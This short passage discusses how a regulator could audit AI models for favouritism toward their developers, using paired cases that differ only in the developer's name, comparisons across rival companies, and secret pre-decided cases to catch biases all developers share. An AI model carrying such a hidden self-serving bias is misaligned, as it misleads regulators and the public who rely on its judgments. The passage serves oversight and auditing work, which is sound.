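A regulator could look for the crudest favouritism by giving the model pairs of cases that differ only in the developer's name. It could also compare models from rival companies. Neither check would reveal a bias that all developers share, such as a preference for weak duties on everyone. The regulator would need a model whose training it controlled to detect that kind of bias, or at least a set of cases that independent lawyers had decided in advance and kept secret from the companies.
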